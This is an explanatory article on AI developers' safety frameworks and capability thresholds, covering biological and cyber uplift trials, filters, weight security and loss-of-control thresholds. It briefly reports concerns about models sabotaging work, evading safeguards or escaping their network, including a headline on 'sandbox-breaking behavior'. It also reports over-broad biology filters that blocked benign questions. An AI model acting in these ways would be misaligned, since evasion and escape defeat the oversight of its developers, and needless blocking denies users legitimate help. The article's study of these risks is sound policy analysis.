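# Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies: biological uplift, cyberattack uplift, loss of control, emotional dependence and job loss

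## Safety frameworks and the thresholds they name

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other makers of the most capable ("frontier") models have published such policies since 2023. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now expect something similar by law. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, each of which describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with ordinary scientific training to make a known biological weapon, and sets out how the developer will respond if the model can do it.

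Five dangers recur in the debate over where to set these thresholds. Biological uplift and cyberattack uplift are dangers of misuse. "Uplift" means how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, such as internet search. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Emotional dependence means relying on an AI for emotional needs in a way that harms a person's wellbeing or relationships. Job loss means AI replacing human workers. Most of the leading frameworks set formal thresholds for the first three dangers. The frameworks barely mention the other two, which people discuss mostly through product tests, essays and public statements.

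### How an if-then rule works

The underlying rule is conditional: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before proceeding. Its appeal is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the rule. Someone who expects AI-designed pathogens within a year can accept it, and so can someone who thinks they are a remote prospect, because the rule requires little until a model has the ability. The developer must still keep testing for X and work out Y before it is needed.

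OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its biological threshold on a threat model, an account of how a capability would lead to harm. In this threat model, people without state backing use an AI model in place of the expert they lack, which makes attacks with known biological or chemical agents more likely. The threshold covers only what the model itself would add, which is meaningful help to a novice compared with what that novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because, if each new model were compared with the latest rival, each would look like a small step, and many small steps could carry the whole industry past the threshold without any one company crossing it.

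Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Testers also try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, because a low score may only mean that they gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk once a model has the ability, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, monitoring accounts and protecting the model from theft.

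At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the people who decide whether the evidence and safeguards suffice work for the company that built the model. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk does. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth", as some lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

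### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Anthropic published the first on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed in December with its original Preparedness Framework. It later wrote that this was well before its models came close to the abilities the framework covers. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024.

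That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more companies joined later. The fullest comparison of the published policies is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in December 2025 counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. So at least eight of the twenty signatories had published no policy that METR counted.

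All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover theft. Only nine contain capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy deals with risks far less severe than mass-casualty weapons, such as malware and insecure code. In the policies that do have thresholds, METR found three threat models most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI research automation, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers and so speed up AI progress. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had drawn up nearly the same list six months earlier. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and "advanced autonomous behavior", and states that methods for assessing the last were still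 evolving.

Developers agreed early that loss of control belonged on the list, but they have kept changing which abilities they treat as warning signs of it, and this area has changed far more than the other two. Google DeepMind's first framework had a domain for autonomy alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces the autonomy domain with stealth and research automation. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that the ability, at the levels it first had in mind, did not call for stronger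 safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category and kept only self-improvement from it among the abilities it formally tracks.

By the end of 2025, the frameworks also had a legal basis. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Including such a tier is sensible, because thresholds the current model has already passed can't be used to flag new dangers in the next one.

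### What happens when a model crosses a line

Crossing a threshold seldom means that the developer stops. The frameworks offer a ladder of responses, and halting is the top rung.

The mildest response to reaching a threshold is more testing. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the capability threshold itself. When a model reaches one, staff, with outside experts where needed, assess how close it is to the capability threshold. If they judge it still distant and the risk acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomous replication worked similarly, prompting further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards.

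The next measure is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. A thief who copies them can run the model and remove whatever safeguards its maker trained in. Google DeepMind uses a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research institute. DeepMind recommends a level it calls 2+ for models past its biological or cyber threshold, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's own AI research teams. For some thresholds, security controls are the only response. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists nothing else in its table of responses for the lower of its two self-improvement levels.

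The third step is to put safeguards in place before release, and most of the public argument about thresholds is about this step. Typical safeguards are classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), identity checks for users with special access, and teams who try to break the defences before outsiders do. "Release" can include use inside the company. For a model at the lower of its two cyber levels, OpenAI also wants safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use, because a model that can break into well-defended networks might also be able to escape from the network it runs on.

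Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison set conditions under which the developer withholds a model because its safeguards fall short. Under its policy, for example, Meta releases a model rated high-risk only if mitigations reduce its risk to "moderate or lower".

The last step is to halt training, and the big developers differ on when to do so. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" at its top level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a model past its biological or cyber threshold, Google DeepMind requires protection against misuse only before external release, and training may continue if the weights are secure enough. A promise to pause can therefore refer to training, internal use or release, and a company that keeps one of these promises may not have made the other two.

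OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, correspond to the upper rungs. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

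Anthropic instead tied its responses to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards numbered upwards from ASL-1. Until October 2024 the term also referred to models, which caused some confusion. Since then it has referred only to safeguards, so a model that reaches a capability threshold may require ASL-3 protections, for example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made part of that commitment depend on what rivals do. It also stopped using ASLs to specify future safeguards, having found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It now asks what argument a developer would have to make to show that its system is safe at each threshold, and concedes that one company may find an argument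 strong when another finds it weak. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already running on its models.

### Capability, risk and computing power

Three kinds of threshold appear in these documents and in the laws around them, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards, while a risk threshold concerns how much harm is likely given who has access, what attackers want, and how well the safeguards hold. A model well past the biological capability threshold may pose little risk if only a few dozen vetted scientists use it on a secure server, and a weaker model whose weights anyone can download may pose more. A developer can therefore announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold and sell it the same month without breaking its own rules.

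Meta calls its three levels (moderate or lower, high and critical) risk thresholds, but they combine capability and risk. Its staff rate a model before mitigations but take the planned deployment into account. If Meta intends to publish the weights, they test the model more aggressively, retraining it to bring out hidden abilities. The same model can therefore get a different rating depending on whether Meta plans to release it as an app or as a download. Google DeepMind first assesses whether a model has a given ability, then separately assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The second assessment may consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's model is just as capable and less well guarded, the company may judge that its own release adds little risk.

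A risk threshold also needs a figure for harm, and OpenAI uses two. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the Californian and European rules. The systemic risks it covers include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Yet its upper tiers for biological and cyber risks repeat the older framework's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. OpenAI thus treats the same capabilities as warning signs for harms of very different sizes, which suggests that the capability descriptions are only loosely tied to the harm figures.

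A computing-power threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only a proxy for the model's abilities or risk. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer knows the figure in advance and nobody has to argue about whether tests drew out a model's full abilities. OpenAI notes that its legal framework depends on them, while the Preparedness Framework does not. The proxy may be getting worse, since OpenAI observed in April 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before.

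Developers can still use computing power to decide when to test a model. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full round of tests whenever a model's "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The test results determined which safeguards were required.

### Which policies name which dangers

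The policies change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and version 3.4 appears to be the newest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the main documents still in use, and by the company's own account its replacement is overdue. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models breached another company's systems and Astra's abilities first began to show, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way, but no third version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, describes the company's practice in research, internal deployment and external deployment, but it is no substitute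 for a list of thresholds.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy and loss of control. xAI (2026) lists offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation among its risk domains. According to METR's tabulation, xAI's earlier policy grouped CBRN and cyber weapons under malicious use.

| Policy and latest version | Biological uplift | Cyberattack uplift | Loss of control | Emotional dependence | Job loss |
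|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Two thresholds | No threshold | Thresholds for sabotage by misaligned systems and for automated research | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 15, 2025 | High and Critical | High and Critical | High and Critical for self-improvement; replication, long-range autonomy and evasion of safeguards under study | No threshold | No threshold |
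| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 17, 2026 | One critical level, one lower "tracked" level | One critical level | One tracked level for stealth, two critical levels for AI research | No threshold | No threshold |
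| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold; further threat models under study | No threshold | No threshold |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Threshold, within CBRN | Threshold | Thresholds for loss of control and for advanced autonomy | Not in the 2025 version | Not in the 2025 version |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework, June 30, 2026 | Within malicious use in the 2025 version | Risk domain | Risk domain | Not in the 2025 version | Not in the 2025 version |

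Anthropic's current policy is unusual in having no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the company's 2025 policy. None of the twelve policies in METR's comparison lists emotional dependence or job loss among its threat models, and the newer versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set no threshold for either.

The criteria for setting a threshold largely explain why job loss and emotional dependence lack one. OpenAI formally tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of, say, 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta uses very similar criteria, and OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as a partial source. Job loss could well count as severe, since hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage qualifies. But it would probably unfold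 over years, and governments have remedies for unemployment, however imperfect, so it fails the last condition. Emotional dependence also fails that condition because it builds up over months of conversation, one person at a time.

Meta writes that harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly repair, "remain serious" and belong to its other safety processes. Anthropic reserves its policy for catastrophic risks and points to its usage rules and societal impacts research for the rest. These other processes lack an if-then rule that obliges the company to hold a model back once harm reaches a described level.

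Manipulation is the risk in these documents closest to emotional dependence. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, chose to address it through monitoring after release and through its terms of service, which limit political campaigning and lobbying. Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation reappeared in the company's legal framework as an exploratory category with no defined tiers. OpenAI still holds that monitoring how people use a released model may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

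## Biological uplift

Biology was the first area in which Anthropic and OpenAI activated the stronger safeguards that their frameworks call for. Both did so in mid-2025, without being sure that their models had reached the threshold. This is hard to determine partly because uplift depends on what people could do without the model. A chatbot that explains how a virus copies itself gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same explanation in a textbook, even if the chatbot would do well in an exam. To measure uplift, testers need one group with the model, another without it, and a fair way to grade what the two groups produce.

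### A trial and its arithmetic

Anthropic ran such a trial on Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in May 2025, and described it in the model's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. Outside contractors, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, because refusals reveal little about what the model can do. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

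The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. Uplift is the second figure divided by the first:

63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic reported 2.53 times the control score, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. The group using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control score. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from the previous generation, had been 1.53.

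Anthropic compared these numbers with two thresholds. It considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 times or less, and thought that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 fell just under the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible with groups this small. If the true scores were 76% and 12%, the most worrying ends of their margins of error, the uplift would be more than 6 times. At the opposite ends, 50% and 38%, it would be 1.3 times.

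The control group scored 25% in this trial, so even a perfect plan would have scored only 4 times as much, and no model could have reached a ratio of 5. Anthropic had an alternative threshold for raw rather than relative uplift, which may have been meant to cover such cases. Ratios can also overstate how much a model helps, since going from 2% to 8% is a fourfold gain but the plan is still hopeless. In Anthropic's trial, every participant made critical errors, including those who had Opus 4.

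Few developers had published comparable results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 early in 2024. Meta wrote in its Llama 4 model card that it had tested novices, but it published no results. The lack of published results matters more for Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek than for most, because both have released model weights that anyone can download and cheaply strip of safeguards.

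### Novices with known agents, experts with new ones

The frameworks separate two kinds of help. A model might enable people with little training to make something that specialists already know how to make, or it might enable specialists to make something new.

Anthropic's first threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Its recent system cards call this level CB-1. OpenAI's High threshold is similar in that it also concerns known threats and counts "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. But the companies measure uplift from different years. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT, while Anthropic compared Opus 4 with the tools of 2023. The same model should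 therefore show slightly more uplift by OpenAI's standard.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defined the user by resources instead of training. Its threshold covered models that give actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. That definition could include a small group with a trained biologist and little money, which a strict reading of "novice" would exclude.

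OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, covers a model that can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". It also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic added its first separate threshold for advanced weapons programmes in March 2025, covering models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026.

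The current version, known as CB-2, concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if the team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit, and carry a new weapon from design through to use. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the revision narrowed the threshold to substituting for scarce expertise and left out other ways a model could help. The older wording supports his objection. In 2025 Anthropic's description of the danger to watch for included "substantially accelerating existing processes", which a model could do for a programme that already employs the right specialists.

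### Treating the first threshold as reached

Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Opus 4. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, stated that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it could no longer do.

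The planning trial was one of several tests behind the decision, and the results were mixed. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treated as a sign that the model needed ASL-3. On a second, it scored 0.72, in a middle range that called for more testing. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and slightly worse than the previous model. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. The following month, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these could establish that a model would help amateurs develop a weapon.

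Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, blocked only a limited class of dangerous material. The company was mainly worried about long, step-by-step assistance and universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards that work repeatedly across many questions. It did not try to block single well-known facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, giving staff a better chance of noticing.

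In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that these filters had not run on a large set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number as 133 million. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the gap was less dangerous than it would have been in the public product. But it lasted for eleven months in which the company was relying on the filters.

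OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the agent High for biology and chemistry and applied the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning alert threshold for its biological level. In November, it judged that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the full level.

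Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts how the companies' language then grew firmer. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities". Anthropic had previously applied those protections only because it could not rule such capabilities out.

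### Strong scores, weak laboratory results

Early trials found almost no uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) reported on 36 people, some experts and others students or novices, who planned a hypothetical attack with or without a chatbot. Users of one chatbot did slightly worse than people with only the internet, and users of another did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants had ordinary public versions of the chatbots, which repeatedly refused their requests. RAND ran the experiment in 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

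OpenAI avoided the refusals in its own trial in early 2024 by giving participants a research version of GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and again found no significant effect. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. If that pattern is real, the model helps people who already know some biology the most, although the lower thresholds are about novices.

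Scores on written tests soon rose sharply. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems that specialists struggle to answer even with internet access. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The experts averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. Anthropic's previous model had already passed that average by the time the company tested Opus 4, so the test could no longer show whether a model was safely below it.

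People who use the models gain some of this ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who had language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who didn't (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they didn't make full use of the models' abilities.

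The effect has so far been much harder to find in real laboratories. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, only eight participants carried out basic laboratory procedures, using either Claude or the internet. Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it saw no evidence of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The group with a language model did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant.

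In the largest trial so far, the nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices in summer 2025 to attempt five laboratory tasks, with help from either that year's leading language models or the internet without AI. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Only 5 to 7% of participants in either group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with a model succeeded about 1.4 times as often, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility that the models reduced success.

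That range is wide enough to include the 2.53 from Anthropic's planning trial, although the two trials measured different things. Between 5% and 7% of half the participants is only four or five people, so a few more successes in one group would have changed the result. In Anthropic's pilot, by contrast, the tasks were so easy that people without the model could do little worse than people with it. A trial is most informative when some of the control group succeed and many fail, and neither of these trials met that condition on its main outcome.

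The written and practical results could both be true even if the statistics were perfect. A novice who gets an excellent answer about a failed experiment still has to notice what went wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice without practised manual skills. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that part of this skill, which many people think no text can teach, may only seem unteachable because people can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can hold those facts in context, so if Götting is right, better models could remove some of the obstacle, though not the part that depends on manual skill.

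A planning trial doesn't require participants to buy equipment or keep a culture alive. A laboratory trial does require the practical work, but the organisers supply a room and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Errors also take longer to fix in the laboratory, where a contaminated culture may set the work back by days, while a bad plan can be rewritten in an afternoon.

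Active Site tested models from mid-2025, and the leading developers had released stronger ones by the time its results appeared. The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a trial of that size with one. There also seem to be no laboratory trials of experts, which is a serious gap if experts gain the most from these models.

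### Why attacks are rare, and whether that is reassuring

Sceptics say that a lack of knowledge may not be what holds attackers back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest modern biological attack in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether attackers lacked knowledge, materials, nerve or something else.

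Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also starts from the rarity of attacks but draws the opposite conclusion. Most people who want to kill at random don't know how to make a pathogen, and Amodei fears that a capable model would give them that ability. A long record without attacks is weak evidence against this, because AI would change the condition that produced the record. But the argument depends on people being able to use the model to make up for the skill they lack, which Active Site's novices found very difficult.

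Both sides of the debate over biological uplift can cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members killed 14 people in 1995 by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The cult had the money and the will, and had managed to make sarin, but spread it badly. A better method might have killed hundreds. A sceptic can take this as proof that many things have to go right for such an attack to succeed. Götting and others worry about the same failure because language models are already good at planning and logistics, while most tests concentrate on making a pathogen rather than using it.

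Anthropic concedes that an attack is unlikely and that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. It puts biology first because a successful attack could spread a virus far beyond the people the attacker meant to harm. It also argues that some practical barriers are weakening as custom DNA gets cheaper and standard equipment becomes easier to buy.

Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed were more worried about a disgruntled virologist with a good model than about a beginner, and the trial results suggest the same. They also suggest that model safeguards are only one of the useful defences. As of February 2026, American law did not require companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. This is a good argument for screening DNA orders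 but a weak one against filtering chatbots, because an attacker would have to get past both.

### The newest models and the second threshold

Anthropic's argument is no longer about novices. By 2026, the company accepted that its best models had the abilities described in CB-1, and the open question was how close they were to CB-2, the threshold for new weapons.

Anthropic's trials now involve trained biologists. In late 2025, it reported that people with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In spring 2026, participants scored 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7, and graders found none of the plans fully workable. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the later model was weaker, because the tasks and participants differed and a trained control group's higher score limits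 how large the ratio can be.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said this was less clear than for its earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, is the latest in the line, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a description of the expert exercise behind that last verdict. Teams of specialists had 16 hours to work with the model on scenarios that seem to be harmless stand-ins for weapons work. One concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would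 take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is more than seven times as long as the teams had. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model kept citing research that was only loosely relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes.

The model saved specialists a great deal of time but had poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing. Under CB-2's current wording, the poor judgment counts for more, because speed alone does not replace a world-leading specialist. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what result would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raised a related objection to the assessment of the previous model. Most of the case rested on the judgment of human experts, possibly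 fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. So small a group may well be right, but replacing one or two of the experts could have changed the answer.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of a single model on June 9. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations. When Fable's filters caught a question on a restricted topic, a weaker Claude model answered instead. The company expected the filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users interested in biology had a much worse experience than that average suggests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them.

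Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, a much broader restriction than the narrow filters of 2025. It explained why in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7. Its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and it had not yet built a filter that could separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology, so Anthropic released it with restrictions that mainly affected biologists.

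The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company rewrote the filter's rules for what to allow, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. Users could now get Fable's own answers about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors and nurses got more help with clinical work. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

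Those fields are difficult to unblock because the same work can serve either purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A few questions from such a project give a filter little evidence of its purpose, and a careful attacker would make their questions look like ordinary research.

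Anthropic has kept loosening the filters since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though it still blocked most biology research tasks. For professional researchers, Anthropic now checks the user instead of the question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. This restores legitimate scientists' access to the model's full abilities, but much of the protection that the filters provided now depends on the vetting. The person most specialists fear is a trained biologist with bad intentions, who could work at an approved laboratory.

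## Cyberattack uplift

Testers can measure hacking ability more directly than biological uplift. They can detect within seconds that a model has broken into a test computer, but nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working biological weapon. Deciding how to respond to the result of a hacking test is harder than measuring it, because defenders need almost the same ability as attackers.

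A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, such as read another user's files. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Many vulnerabilities never cause harm because nobody manages to build a reliable exploit for them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. A hardened target is a system whose owners have closed the easy ways in and added several layers of defence, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. Modern web browsers, for example, run each page in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer.

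### What each threshold requires

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, presumably those that a real attacker would find useful. The threshold is mostly about volume and doesn't mention the user's skill, whereas the biological High threshold is about novices who gain an expert's ability. A gang that already knows how to break into companies might break into far more of them, and OpenAI says it worries that this would upset the present balance between attack and defence.

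A model also reaches the Critical threshold by meeting either of two criteria. The first is that it can use tools, with no human help, to find zero-days in many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, and can build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out against hardened targets. OpenAI fears that a single actor with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. It considers new kinds of operation the most serious threat because defenders can't predict them.

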